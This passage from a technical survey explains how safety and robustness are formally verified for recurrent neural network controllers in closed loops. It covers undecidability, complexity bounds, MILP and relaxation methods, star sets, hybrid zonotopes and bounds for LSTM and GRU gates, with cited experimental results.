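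Volume is an awkward measure for a safety proof. In the two-variable loop, the feasible memories at a reading of 0.4 are two isolated points, which have no length, so the volume of violations would be zero even if both led to a bad action. Marzari and Marchesini describe the feasible set as lower-dimensional than the space around it. A proof of action safety has to answer the yes-or-no question of whether any feasible memory leads to a bad action. The #P-hardness of exact counting also does not rule out good estimates.

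### What unlimited time makes impossible

*Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) showed that a finite recurrent network with rational weights, started from a hidden state of zero, can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. Its construction of a universal machine needed up to 100,000 neurons. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) reduced this to 1,058.

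The construction stores an entire tape in the digits of a few numbers. It splits the tape at the machine's current position into two stacks of bits and writes each stack as a base-4 fraction q, using the digit 1 for a 0 bit and the digit 3 for a 1 bit. A stack with a 1 on top of a 0 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. Adding a 1 to the top of a stack changes q to q/4 + 3/4, and removing a 1 from the top changes q to 4q − 3. To read the top bit, a neuron computes 4q − 2 and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Each neuron in this network computes a linear function of its inputs and clips the result, so neurons can perform all of these operations.

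No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it will ever halt. A recurrent network with rational weights and exact arithmetic can simulate any Turing machine and signal with one neuron when it halts, so no algorithm can decide for every such network whether a given neuron will ever take a given value. If that value counts as unsafe, safety over unlimited time is undecidable. A sound verifier for all such controllers therefore cannot always finish with a definite answer.

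Individual controllers can still have proofs. The two-variable loop has one, because x² + h² halves at every step, so the pair (x, h) can never leave the disc of radius 1. That disc is an inductive invariant, a set that contains the start and that the loop cannot leave. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, search for invariants of recurrent networks automatically. Because the problem is undecidable, any such search must fail or run for ever on some networks.

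The unlimited-time problem is undecidable even when the controller has no memory. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved this for a ReLU controller with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. The plant just takes the controller's command as its new state. That state stores a program's current line and two counters as three numbers, and the network carries out one instruction per step. Schilling and Zimmermann also point out that sufficiently complex plants make the problem undecidable with no controller at all.

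They also found that, for plants that switch between linear modes, a procedure that checks one horizon after another is certain to find an unsafe run if one exists, but may never stop if the loop is safe.

### Bounded horizons and finite precision

The question becomes decidable for ReLU controllers and piecewise-linear plants when the horizon is fixed. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) measured how the difficulty grows with the time limit T. They asked whether a ReLU network with only four neurons per layer, applied repeatedly to its own output, can get from some starting point in a given region to a target region within T steps.

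The problem's complexity depends on how its size is measured. If a horizon of T steps counts as T symbols of input, the problem is NP-complete, so an unsafe run can be checked quickly once found, but no method finds one quickly in every case unless P equals NP. If T is written in binary, so that a million steps take only 20 digits, the problem is NEXP-complete, and even checking a proposed run can take exponential time. If the number of steps has no limit, the problem is undecidable.

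Checking a single pass through a feedforward network of the same width is also NP-complete. For a short horizon, memory therefore makes the problem larger but doesn't put it in a harder complexity class. These worst-case results don't predict how long a verifier will take on a particular trained controller.

For smooth activation functions such as tanh, whether exact verification is decidable depends on contested mathematical hypotheses. Bournez and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance δ. The verifier must flag any system with a run that comes within δ of the target and clear any system whose runs all stay more than 2δ away. This version is also NP-complete with six neurons per layer and T counted in symbols.

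The undecidability results also depend on exact arithmetic. In the base-4 construction, each stored bit uses two binary digits, so a 32-bit floating-point number, with 24 significant binary digits, can hold only about twelve stored bits. Bournez and colleagues describe the same limit in terms of errors. Each shift of the simulated tape multiplies an error by four, so a rounding error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ grows to about 1 after twelve shifts. They believe, but have not proved, that the NEXP-complete and undecidable cases do not arise for networks that never amplify differences.

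*Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* by Blanc (2023) concludes from this sensitivity that reachability is decidable if arbitrarily small disturbances never change which states a system can reach. Undecidability is therefore, in a sense, an artefact of assuming exactness. When a system tolerates disturbances of a known size that is not too small, and its update is smooth enough and quick to compute, the problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly a very long time. *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* by Blanc (2026) shows that, under some further conditions, it is also among the hardest problems in that class. Physical controllers have to tolerate small disturbances anyway, but someone still has to establish that a given loop does.

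*Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) objects that the Turing-machine result relies on two unrealistic assumptions: infinite precision and an unlimited number of steps for an input of a given length. The second is less unrealistic for a controller, because the starting state serves as the input and the loop may then run indefinitely.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) notes that a finite-precision recurrent network with D hidden values of k bits each is a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states. If the plant model is finite too, a verifier can in principle follow every run until it repeats a state, so even safety over unlimited time is decidable. But with 16 hidden values of 32 bits each, the controller alone has 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, states. If the plant model keeps exact real numbers, rounding in the controller does not make the whole loop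 finite, and the problem can remain undecidable.

Rounding also matters for positive results, because a proof about exact arithmetic doesn't automatically cover the program running on the hardware. A verifier can treat rounding as bounded noise. In the two-variable loop, each step multiplies old errors by 0.71, so rounding errors of at most ε per step never add up to more than about 3.4ε.

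## Proofs over a fixed number of steps: unrolling and set propagation

A plain recurrent network with ReLU activations only adds, multiplies by constants and replaces negative values with zero. If the plant model is also piecewise linear, the closed loop over a fixed number of steps is a piecewise-linear function, and a verifier can in principle check every piece. The number of pieces can double with each ReLU, so practical methods differ mainly in which pieces they merge.

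### Unstable ReLUs

Suppose a verifier has shown that the input s of a ReLU lies between p and q. If p ≥ 0, the output y equals s, and if q ≤ 0, y is zero. In both cases the ReLU is linear over the whole range and adds no difficulty. If p < 0 < q, the ReLU is called unstable, because it is on in some runs and off in others. The amount of computation most methods in this section need depends more on the number of unstable ReLUs than on the size of the network.

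Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022), in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, write out the two usual treatments. The exact one introduces a variable μ that is either 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ s,  y ≤ s − (1 − μ)p,  y ≤ μq.

These inequalities force y = s when μ = 1 and y = 0 when μ = 0. A problem with linear constraints and some whole-number variables is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), for which good commercial solvers exist. N unstable ReLUs give up to 2^N combinations of zeros and ones, although a solver can often rule out many at once.

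The triangle relaxation drops μ and keeps three inequalities:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ s,  y ≤ q(s − p)/(q − p).

The linear constraints describe a triangle around the bent graph of the ReLU, the smallest convex region that contains the graph over its input range. If the input ranges from p < 0 to q > 0, the triangle's area is −pq/2, so the relaxation is loose when the range extends far on both sides of zero. Without whole-number variables, the problem becomes a linear program, which is much easier to solve.

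A ReLU version of the earlier two-variable loop shows the difference in tightness. Let the memory be a running sum that never falls below zero:

h′ = max(0, h + x),  u = −h′,  x′ = x − h′.

The memory starts at zero and x starts between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU is unstable, with p = −1 and q = 1. The true x′ is x for negative x and zero otherwise, so it lies in [−1, 0]. Separate intervals for x and h′ give x′ the range [−2, 1], because they allow x = −1 together with h′ = 1. The triangle requires h′ ≤ (x + 1)/2, which excludes that pair, and the resulting range for x′ is exactly [−1, 0].

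### Linear bounds carried back through time

Solving a linear program for every bound is still slow for a large network. Linear bound propagation keeps only one line above each ReLU and one below it, so it can compute bounds with matrix multiplications alone. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line is y = αs, where the analyst can choose any α between 0 and 1.

The upper bound on x′ depends on the choice of α. In the example, h′ ≥ αx gives x′ ≤ (1 − α)x, so the bound is 1 for α = 0 and 0 for α = 1. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) uses a lower line parallel to the upper one, which gives α = 0.5 and a bound of 0.5 in this example.

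Lin and Hong work through the method for a recurrent network with two steps. In the notation used earlier, with one output u = W₃h(2) + d and h(0) = 0, the calculation starts at the output and replaces h(2) by its lines:

u ≤ Λ₂(W₁o(2) + W₂h(1) + b) + constant.

Here Λ₂ is W₃ with each entry multiplied by the slope of a line. A positive entry needs the upper line and a negative entry the lower one, since otherwise the result would not be an upper bound. Doing the same to h(1), with the entries of Λ₂W₂ now deciding which line to use, gives

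u ≤ Λ₁W₁o(1) + Λ₂W₁o(2) + constant.

The right-hand side is linear in the observations, so if every entry of every observation can change by up to ε, the maximum of the right-hand side is its value at the original observations plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. The lower bound uses the opposite lines.

Each earlier step adds another factor of W₂, so a loose linear bound at the first step affects every later hidden state. Lin and Hong therefore split unstable ReLUs into a positive and a negative case, starting with the early steps, because the ReLU is linear in each case and can be bounded exactly. They choose which ReLUs to split by ranking the hidden units by their estimated contribution to the output.

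They tested this on classifiers that read images as sequences, with 50 inputs per network. For each input they increased ε until the linear bounds failed, then tried to recover the proof by splitting. With 64 ReLU units, splitting recovered 32 of 50 proofs for sequences of eight steps but only 12 for 32 steps. On pen strokes from handwritten digits, it recovered 10 proofs at 30 steps and 3 at 45. A fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the error in a longer sequence. These tests were open-loop, so no errors passed through a plant.

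### Unrolling a recurrent controller inside its loop

In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) presented what was, to their knowledge, the first method for verifying a recurrent controller in a closed loop. They call the controller the agent and the plant the environment. The controller is a ReLU recurrent network whose hidden state starts at zero. The starting set, the observations and the plant's motion must be described by linear constraints, with integer variables if necessary, so a nonlinear plant first needs a piecewise-linear approximation.

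Their method can check two kinds of requirement. The first is that a condition holds after exactly k steps, for instance that a cart is within ten metres of the start of its track after five steps. The second is that one condition becomes true within k steps and another holds until then. To use the first kind to prove that a loop avoids an unsafe region throughout a horizon, an analyst has to check every step up to the horizon.

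Unrolling copies the recurrent layer once per step. For three observations, leaving out the biases,

h(1) = σ(W₁o(1)),  h(2) = σ(W₁o(2) + W₂h(1)),  h(3) = σ(W₁o(3) + W₂h(2)).

This is a feedforward network with three layers that share their weights. Its input is the whole sequence, but the third layer needs o(3), which therefore has to travel through the first two layers unchanged. Akintunde and colleagues compare two ways of arranging this:

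- "Input on start" multiplies every observation by W₁ in the first layer and carries the products forward until their turn comes.
- "Input on demand" carries the raw observations forward and multiplies each one only in the layer that uses it.

Both networks compute the same function as the original. Their sizes differ because W₁ usually turns a short observation into a longer vector, with one number for each hidden unit.

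The verification procedure collects constraints in time order, beginning with those for the starting set. For each step, it adds constraints for the observation, a copy of the network unrolled to that length, and the plant's motion under the resulting command. It then adds the negation of the requirement and passes all the constraints to a MILP solver. Any solution is a complete run that violates the requirement. If there is no solution, the requirement holds for every starting state. The procedure is therefore sound and complete for this horizon and plant model.

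The test task was to keep a simulated pendulum upright by pushing it left or right with a fixed force. The controller had 16 hidden units, and a feedforward ReLU network approximated the pendulum's motion. The pendulum started up to π/64 radians to the right of vertical, moving right at up to 0.3 radians per second. Akintunde and colleagues asked whether it could be more than ε radians to the left of vertical after n steps, for four values of ε and n up to eight. The table gives the size of the MILP and the solver time for ε = π/10.

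| Steps | Variables, on start | Variables, on demand | Time, on start | Time, on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 736 | 620 | 0.05 s | 0.06 s |
| 4 | 2,494 | 1,590 | 2.6 s | 2.2 s |
| 6 | 5,788 | 3,008 | 74 s | 14 s |
| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 | 693 s | 0.7 s |

Akintunde and colleagues write that input on demand was faster in all cases, but it was slightly slower in a few cases with two or three steps. It was much faster at long horizons. The requirement probably fails at eight steps, which would explain why the time dropped from 14 seconds at six steps to 0.7 seconds at eight. A solver can stop at the first unsafe run it finds, whereas a proof has to exclude them all, so the drop doesn't mean that longer proofs are easier. The longest solving time with input on demand was 32 seconds, at seven steps.

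The method found a real fault in the controller. With the pendulum initially upright and motionless, the controller pushed left three times in a row and let the pendulum pass π/70 to the left of vertical without pushing back.

In both variants the number of variables grows with the cube of the horizon, because the procedure adds a whole new unrolled network at every step and each network also carries the observations it hasn't used yet. Adding one copy of the recurrent layer per step would be enough, since the hidden state at step n depends only on the previous hidden state and the new observation. The number of variables would then grow in proportion to the horizon, though the worst-case solving time would still be exponential.

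The pendulum is also an easy test of memory, because the controller received both the angle and the angular velocity and so did not need memory. The size, 16 units over eight steps, is also small compared with most of the controllers described earlier.

### Bounding the whole loop or one step at a time

A verifier can unroll the system and treat the whole horizon as one problem, or it can bound the states after one step, for example with a box, and use that bound as the starting set for the next step. Chen and colleagues call these approaches one-shot and recursive. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) calls them symbolic and concrete, and describes scalability as the key challenge of the symbolic approach.

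The second step of the ReLU loop shows that the box loses the relation between x′ and h′. After one step, x′ lies in [−1, 0] and h′ in [0, 1], so a recursive analysis with triangles has to allow x′ = −1 together with h′ = 1. This gives a lower bound of −1.5 on x after the second step. In the true loop, x′ = x − h′, so x′ + h′ always equals the original x. A one-shot analysis keeps this equation, so the input of the second ReLU is x itself and the computed range after two steps is [−1, 0], which is exact.

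Chen and colleagues prove that one-shot bounds are at least as tight as recursive ones for a broad class of verifiers, which they call separable. A separable verifier describes each layer by its own constraints, with no hidden variables shared between layers. The class includes exact MILP solvers, the triangle relaxation and backward linear bound propagation. Putting a box around an intermediate state can only add possibilities, so any solution of the one-shot problem also solves the recursive one.

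The result does not hold for every verifier. Forward linear bound propagation, which pushes linear bounds from the input towards the output, isn't separable. On a network that imitated a two-dimensional oscillator, its one-shot bounds were looser than its recursive ones after only two steps.

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a feedforward network with two layers of 100 units to imitate a cart-pole system and its controller together. One-shot analysis with triangles gave useful bounds for 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds of motion, while the boxes from recursive analysis became very loose within eight steps. For those eight steps, one-shot analysis took 161 seconds and recursive analysis took 3.1 seconds. They also tested backward linear bounds, which take less computation, on a version of the system with a separate controller network and disturbances. There, both approaches became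 too loose after three steps. These controllers had no memory, but the theorem also applies to unrolled recurrent controllers because it covers any network without loops.

More complex shapes can reduce the loss from recursion. In two dimensions, Chen and colleagues replaced boxes with eight-sided polygons, and the gap shrank. This approach requires much more computation for a controller with memory. A box around the 76-dimensional joint state of the earlier 64-unit example has 152 faces. Diagonal constraints for every pair of variables, like those of the eight-sided polygon, would add another 11,400. Chen and colleagues recommend analysing as many steps in one piece as time and computer memory allow.

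### Star sets and the link between hidden states

Set propagation follows a set through the network instead of building one large network first. Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, use star sets. A star consists of all points

c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ,

where c is a centre, the v's are fixed vectors, and the coefficients α satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Multiplying a star by a matrix changes only c and the vectors. The coefficients and their inequalities stay the same, so two quantities computed from the same coefficients remain linked.

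For a recurrent network, Tran and colleagues compute the set H(t) of hidden states as

H(t) = σ((W₂H(t−1) + b) ⊕ W₁O(t)),

where O(t) is the set of possible observations. The symbol ⊕ is the Minkowski sum, which adds every point of one set to every point of the other. In terms of stars, it places the two lists of coefficients side by side. H(t) therefore still contains the coefficients of H(t−1) and all their inequalities, which preserves the dependence between successive hidden states.

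In the exact version of the method, each unstable ReLU can split a star into two, one for each sign of its input. With n hidden units, there can be up to 2^(Tn) stars of hidden states after T steps, although the actual number is often far smaller. In the ReLU loop, the first step splits the starting range at x = 0. The second ReLU has the same input x, whose sign is now fixed on each half, so two steps produce two stars instead of four.

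The over-approximate version keeps a single star instead of splitting it. For each unstable ReLU, it adds a new coefficient for the output, constrained by the three triangle inequalities. These inequalities depend on the ReLU's input range, which the method can compute with linear programs, estimate quickly from the ranges of the coefficients, or find by combining the two.

Tran and colleagues tested both versions on networks that identify a speaker from a sequence of 40-number inputs. They checked whether changes of up to 0.01 at each step could alter the network's answer. The tests were all open-loop and used 25 randomly generated inputs and up to 20 steps.

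On a small network with one recurrent layer, the exact version was on average about ten times faster at 20 steps than the unrolling tool of Akintunde and colleagues. Times varied widely between inputs. Ten of the 25 inputs still had a single star at the end and took at most 0.03 seconds each. For the hardest input, the number of stars rose from 3 at five steps to 34, 377 and 4,181 at ten, 15 and 20 steps, growing by a factor of about 1.6 per step. That input and one other took 87 percent of the total time. Exact analysis can therefore become impractical for some of a controller's starting sets while staying fast for others.

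Tran and colleagues report that the over-approximate version is 100 to 5,000 times faster than RnnVerify, the invariant-based tool of Jacoby and colleagues. The comparison used six networks, each with up to eight memory units followed by five feedforward layers of 32 units. The table shows how many of 25 inputs were proved robust at 20 steps, and the average time.

| Memory units in the two recurrent layers | RnnVerify | Stars, ranges from linear programs | Stars, quick ranges |
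|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 25 in 5.0 s | 23 in 0.08 s | 23 in 0.05 s |
| 2 and 2 | 25 in 8.3 s | 9 in 92 s | 6 in 0.28 s |
| 4 and 0 | 12 in 151 s | 25 in 0.13 s | 24 in 0.05 s |
| 4 and 2 | 15 in 14 s | 18 in 14 s | 15 in 0.33 s |
| 4 and 4 | 8 in 2.6 s | 21 in 509 s | 12 in 0.43 s |
| 8 and 0 | 2 in 14 s | 17 in 11 s | 9 in 0.07 s |

The stated speed-ups hold only for some networks and horizons. At 20 steps, the version with quick ranges was more than 100 times faster on two of the six networks and six times faster on the network with four and four units. With ranges from linear programs, stars were almost 200 times slower on that network, though they proved 21 inputs robust instead of 8.

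The results of the baseline, RnnVerify, are also in doubt. On the small network, RnnVerify declared all 25 inputs robust at every horizon, but the exact star method found counterexamples for 12 of them at 20 steps. RnnVerify still declared all 25 robust when Tran and colleagues allowed changes of up to 1, a hundred times larger. If the star method's counterexamples are right, some of RnnVerify's other proofs may be wrong too, and the number of inputs it proved is not a fair target for the other methods.

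*Reachability analysis of recurrent neural networks* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach using sparse star sets. Zhang and Xu say this version scales better.

A closed-loop version of the star method should carry plant state and memory in one star with shared coefficients, and use the Minkowski sum only for sensor noise and disturbances. The Minkowski sum treats the new observation as independent of the hidden state, which is right when an attacker can change each input freely. In a closed loop, however, the observation depends on earlier commands and therefore on earlier hidden states. Adding the two sets as if they were unrelated would still be sound, but it would again include impossible pairs like the one that spoiled the recursive analysis.

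### Hybrid zonotopes in a closed loop

Zhang and Xu keep this link in a closed loop, using hybrid zonotopes as their sets. An ordinary zonotope is a centre plus a sum of vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. A hybrid zonotope also has coefficients that can only be −1 or 1, and linear equations that tie all the coefficients together. Each two-valued coefficient can represent the two sides of an unstable ReLU, so one hybrid zonotope can exactly describe a set that might otherwise require a long list of stars.

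For each step t, the method computes a state-pair set, which contains every pair (x(1), x(t)) of a starting state and the state it leads to. To update a layer of the network, the method needs the layer's own hidden state from the previous step and the current output of the layer below, and both must come from the same starting state. Zhang and Xu ensure this by combining the sets for the two inputs with an operation they call the constrained product, which makes both sets use the same coefficients where they have a common origin.

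Once the state-pair set exists, two different sets are easy to read off:

- The forward reachable set contains the second entries of all pairs whose first entry lies in the starting set.
- The backward reachable set contains the first entries of all pairs whose second entry lies in a given target, such as an unsafe region.

An analyst can prove safety by checking that no forward set touches the unsafe region, which takes one MILP per step. Zhang and Xu generally prefer forward analysis because the starting set is usually much smaller than the whole state space, which backward analysis must cover. Backward sets are more useful when the proof fails, since they identify every starting state that leads to the unsafe region.

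Each unstable ReLU adds one two-valued coefficient, four continuous ones and three equations. The user can limit this growth by capping the number of two-valued coefficients for the ReLUs. The method ranks the unstable ReLUs across all layers and time steps by the area of their triangles. It treats those with the largest triangles exactly, up to the limit, and relaxes the rest. Raising the limit never makes the result looser, and once the limit reaches the number of unstable ReLUs, the result is exact.

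In the earlier two-cart example, where recurrent networks represent both the plant and the controller, Zhang and Xu computed forward sets from the starting state x(1) to x(5), 0.4 seconds later. The sets for x(2) to x(5) involved 3, 5, 6 and 9 unstable ReLUs. A limit of nine therefore gave exact sets, while a limit of two gave larger sets that contained them. They also chose a small unsafe region near the carts' resting position, computed which starting states reach it at the fifth time step, and followed those states forward to obtain every unsafe sequence. They report no run times for this example.

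### Growth without unrolling

Tran and colleagues describe their method as working "without unrolling", as do Zhang and Xu. This is true in that neither method builds a large feedforward network before the analysis starts, but the set still accumulates information about earlier steps. With 40 inputs per step, an exact star after 20 steps has 800 coefficients, and the over-approximate version adds one more for every unstable ReLU. A hybrid zonotope gains a two-valued coefficient for each step at which a ReLU is unstable, even if the same ReLU was unstable at the previous step.

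An exact MILP for the unrolled loop needs the same number of binary variables, provided it has equally good ranges for the ReLU inputs and adds variables only for unstable ReLUs. Avoiding unrolling therefore doesn't remove the main source of exponential growth in computation. But a set can be reused. Once Zhang and Xu have computed a state-pair set, they can check any starting set or unsafe region inside its domain without passing through the network again.

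In the two-cart example, each transition added between one and three unstable ReLUs, with an average of 2.25. At that rate, a controller that makes 100 decisions a second would add more than 1,000 unstable ReLUs in five seconds. The number could be lower if the loop makes the states converge, since narrower ranges leave fewer ReLUs unstable, or higher if the states spread out. Limiting the number of two-valued coefficients keeps the analysis possible over a longer horizon, but a growing share of the ReLUs are then approximated only by a triangle.

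### Exact sets for an imitated plant

Zhang and Xu's forward sets are exact only for a loop of two recurrent networks, one trained to imitate the plant and the other to imitate the controller. In their example, the original plant is a known linear model of two carts, and the original controller is a model predictive controller, which solves an optimization problem at every step. Each network was trained on random sequences generated from the system it imitates. The sets can miss states that the carts would reach, and the proof doesn't bound the difference between the imitated loop and the original.

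This need not be a problem for the controller, because an engineer could install the recurrent network itself. The plant is different, since the carts don't follow the network that imitates them. Zhang and Xu's plant network receives only the commands and starts from a hidden state of zero, so its first prediction depends on the starting state only through the first command. If two starting positions led to the same first command, the network would predict the same next state for both, although the real carts would be in different places.

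The pendulum proofs of Akintunde and colleagues have a milder form of the same limitation, because they also use a network to approximate the plant. A proof about the physical model needs a bound on the approximation error that holds for every possible state and command, and must add that error as noise at each step. If the error is at most e per step and the loop can magnify differences by a factor of 1.5 per step, the total after four steps can reach 8.1e. The sets then over-approximate the physical model's states, even if every ReLU was handled exactly.

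The imitation was not necessary for a linear plant. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) computes exact backward sets for a ReLU network connected directly to a known linear model. A linear model needs only matrix multiplications, which hybrid zonotopes handle exactly, so it adds no two-valued coefficients. Zhang, Zhang and Xu expect their method to extend readily to other plant models. For the two carts, that would mean using the original equations with the recurrent controller, so the exact sets would describe the model of the carts itself.

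## Bounding the gates of LSTM and GRU controllers

Exact methods for ReLU networks work because a ReLU consists of two linear pieces. The recurrent controllers that flew quadrotors and regulated a tokamak plasma are GRUs. These use smooth functions, which no finite number of linear pieces can reproduce exactly. GRUs and LSTMs also multiply varying quantities together. A verifier can enclose each product between simple bounds, but some error remains and carries over to the next step through the memory.

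### The equations

An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, a hidden state h and a cell state c (unrelated to the sensor function c(x) used earlier). It first computes four weighted sums of the new observation and the old hidden state:

F = W₁o(t) + V₁h(t−1) + b₁,  I = W₂o(t) + V₂h(t−1) + b₂,
G = W₃o(t) + V₃h(t−1) + b₃,  Q = W₄o(t) + V₄h(t−1) + b₄.

It then updates both vectors, multiplying entry by entry:

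c(t) = σ(F)·c(t−1) + σ(I)·tanh(G),  h(t) = σ(Q)·tanh(c(t)).

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which lies between 0 and 1. The forget gate σ(F) determines how much of the old cell state remains, the input gate σ(I) determines how much new content enters, and the output gate σ(Q) determines how much of the cell state the rest of the network receives.

A GRU has only a hidden state. With R and Z as two more weighted sums of the same form, its update is

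n(t) = tanh(Wo(t) + b + σ(R)·(Vh(t−1) + d)),
h(t) = σ(Z)·h(t−1) + (1 − σ(Z))·n(t).

LSTMs and GRUs each have three products per unit and time step in which both factors vary. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) call this coupling "cross-nonlinearity" in *POPQORN*. A verifier can enclose the graph of a ReLU or tanh, which has one input, between two lines, but it needs two planes to enclose a product such as σ(a)·tanh(b), which has two inputs.

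### How large the memory can become

Suppose a and b both lie in [−1, 1]. The largest value of σ(a)·tanh(b) is σ(1)·tanh(1) = 0.731 × 0.762 ≈ 0.557, and the smallest is −0.557. If the forget gate never exceeds φ and the new content never exceeds P in size, then

|c(t)| ≤ φ|c(t−1)| + P.

A cell state that starts at zero therefore stays below P/(1 − φ). For P = 0.557 and φ = σ(1) ≈ 0.731, this limit is about 2.07. If the forget gate can reach 0.99, the limit rises to about 55.7, although the bound after 20 steps is only 10.1.

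Because 1/(1 − σ(s)) equals 1 + eˢ, the limit grows exponentially with the largest possible forget-gate input. This input is bounded whenever the observations are, since every entry of h lies between −1 and 1, but the resulting limit can be too loose to be useful. In a layer of 64 units whose recurrent weights all have size 0.1, the hidden state can contribute as much as 6.4 to F. With a bias of 1 and no contribution from the observation, F can reach 7.4, which guarantees only that the cell state stays below about 1,640. Conditions on the weights can give much tighter limits, but they belong to stability theory.

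A large cell state can also affect the controller's behaviour for a long time. Suppose c has reached 55.7. If the forget gate then stays at 0.99 and nothing new is added to the cell, c takes about 400 steps to fall to 1. At 100 decisions a second, tanh(c) therefore stays above 0.76 for about four seconds. A proof that starts from c = 0 and covers a shorter horizon would not cover this.

The GRU avoids the problem because its new hidden state is a weighted average of the old one and n(t), so it stays between −1 and 1 if it starts there. An interval calculation loses this bound if it treats σ(Z) and 1 − σ(Z) as unrelated. If σ(Z) can lie between 0.25 and 0.75, for example, the upper bound on the hidden state grows to 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 after one step and approaches 3 over further steps. Clipping the interval to [−1, 1] at every step is sound and takes almost no computation.

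### Planes above and below a product

The interval [−0.557, 0.557] is exact for the product on its own, but it contains no information about how the product depends on a and b. Two planes retain some of it. For a and b in [−1, 1],

0.28b − 0.1a − 0.177 ≤ σ(a)·tanh(b) ≤ 0.28b + 0.1a + 0.177.

The table compares the planes with the true value at the corners and the centre.

| a | b | Lower plane | True value | Upper plane |
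|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.557 | −0.557 | −0.003 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.203 | 0.205 | 0.357 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.357 | −0.205 | −0.203 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.177 | 0 | 0.177 |

The gap between the planes is 0.354 + 0.2a, so the bound is loosest when the gate is most open. The gap averages 0.354 over the square, compared with 1.114 for the interval. No other pair of planes can do much better. Any upper plane must be at least as high as the surface at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the surface has heights 0.557 and −0.205. The plane's height at the centre is the average of its heights at those two points, so it is at least (0.557 − 0.205)/2 = 0.176. By symmetry, the lower plane is at most −0.176 at the centre. The average gap equals the gap at the centre, so it is at least 0.352.

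A verifier can get below this limit only by making the ranges smaller. Splitting the range of b at zero halves the best average gap to 0.176. If both ranges shrink to [−0.1, 0.1], the best gap is about 0.005, some 70 times smaller than the original. Planes therefore work well when a verifier checks tiny input changes, but much less well when a controller can start from a wide range of states.

The product σ(F)·c(t−1) is also difficult to bound because the gap between its bounding planes grows with the range of the cell state. If F lies in [−1, 1] and c(t−1) in [−L, L], the average gap is at least 0.46L. This minimum is about 0.96 for L = 2.07 and 26 for L = 55.7, while the new content added in one step is at most 0.557. In a GRU, L is never more than 1.

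### Finding good planes

POPQORN was, to Ko and colleagues' knowledge, the first tool to give guaranteed robustness bounds for recurrent networks, including LSTMs and GRUs. It uses gradient descent to find planes that bound the gating operations from above and below, then carries linear bounds from the output back to the inputs, as ReLU verifiers do. A binary search finds the largest input change for which the bounds prove that the network's answer stays the same.

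Ko and colleagues tested their bounding method on networks that read an image of a handwritten digit in strips, one per step. For LSTMs with 32 units, the largest change per pixel that they could prove harmless averaged 0.0202 with four steps, 0.0165 with seven and 0.0099 with 14. The smallest change that an attack needed to alter the answer averaged 0.25, 0.26 and 0.31. The attack's changes were therefore about 13 times the proven limit with four steps and 32 times with 14. The networks with more steps were not easier to attack, so the proven limit probably shrank more because the bounds became looser than because the networks became weaker. The calculations were also slow, taking about four hours for 1,000 inputs on 16 graphics processors with four steps and a day with 14.

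Cert-RNN (Du et al., 2021) encloses the possible inputs in a zonotope and passes it through a plain recurrent network or an LSTM to certify robustness to input changes. It bounds the sigmoid and tanh with tangents and handles the gate products case by case. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) reports that its bounds are tighter than POPQORN's and that it runs at least 19 times as fast.

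*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents Prover, a tool that finds each plane in two stages. For a lower plane, it first samples 100 random points of the rectangle and solves a small linear program for the highest plane that stays below the surface at all of them. This plane may still rise above the surface between the samples, so Prover then computes the largest violation and lowers the plane by that amount, which makes the bound sound despite the random sampling. The largest violation has a closed formula because the extreme points must lie at corners or at the roots of a few simple equations.

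The plane with the smallest gap at one product is not always the best choice for the whole network. Prover therefore repeats the sampling on four triangular parts of the rectangle, which gives five sound planes in total. Any weighted average of sound planes is also sound, so Prover can tune the weights by gradient descent until the final requirement holds or the attempts run out.

One comparison used ten digit images and a 32-unit LSTM, with changes to the first of seven strips. POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image, while Prover took 65 seconds with single planes and 348 with tuned ones. Both versions of Prover also proved larger changes harmless than POPQORN could. Ryou and colleagues then allowed changes of up to 0.01 in every strip. Prover proved 91 percent of images robust for a network with four steps but 63 percent for one with seven. Widening the four-step network from 32 to 128 units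 raised this to 95 percent. Long sequences were a greater obstacle than wide networks, which is a problem for controllers that run for thousands of steps.

Prover also handled larger LSTMs in other classification tasks. One had two layers of 32 units and identified spoken digits from sequences averaging about 15 steps. Another had four layers of 256 units and recognized human activities from accelerations and rotation rates sampled at 50 Hz. A walking robot's controller receives similar signals, but this network used them only for classification.

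POPQORN and Prover both gave weaker guarantees for changes early in a sequence. Ko and colleagues attribute this to the pen strokes they tested, because an early point influences the overall shape more. Ryou and colleagues, who saw the same pattern on image strips, attribute it to approximation errors that build up over the remaining steps. For a controller, it would therefore be hard to tell from the guarantee alone whether an early sensor error is dangerous or just difficult to analyse.

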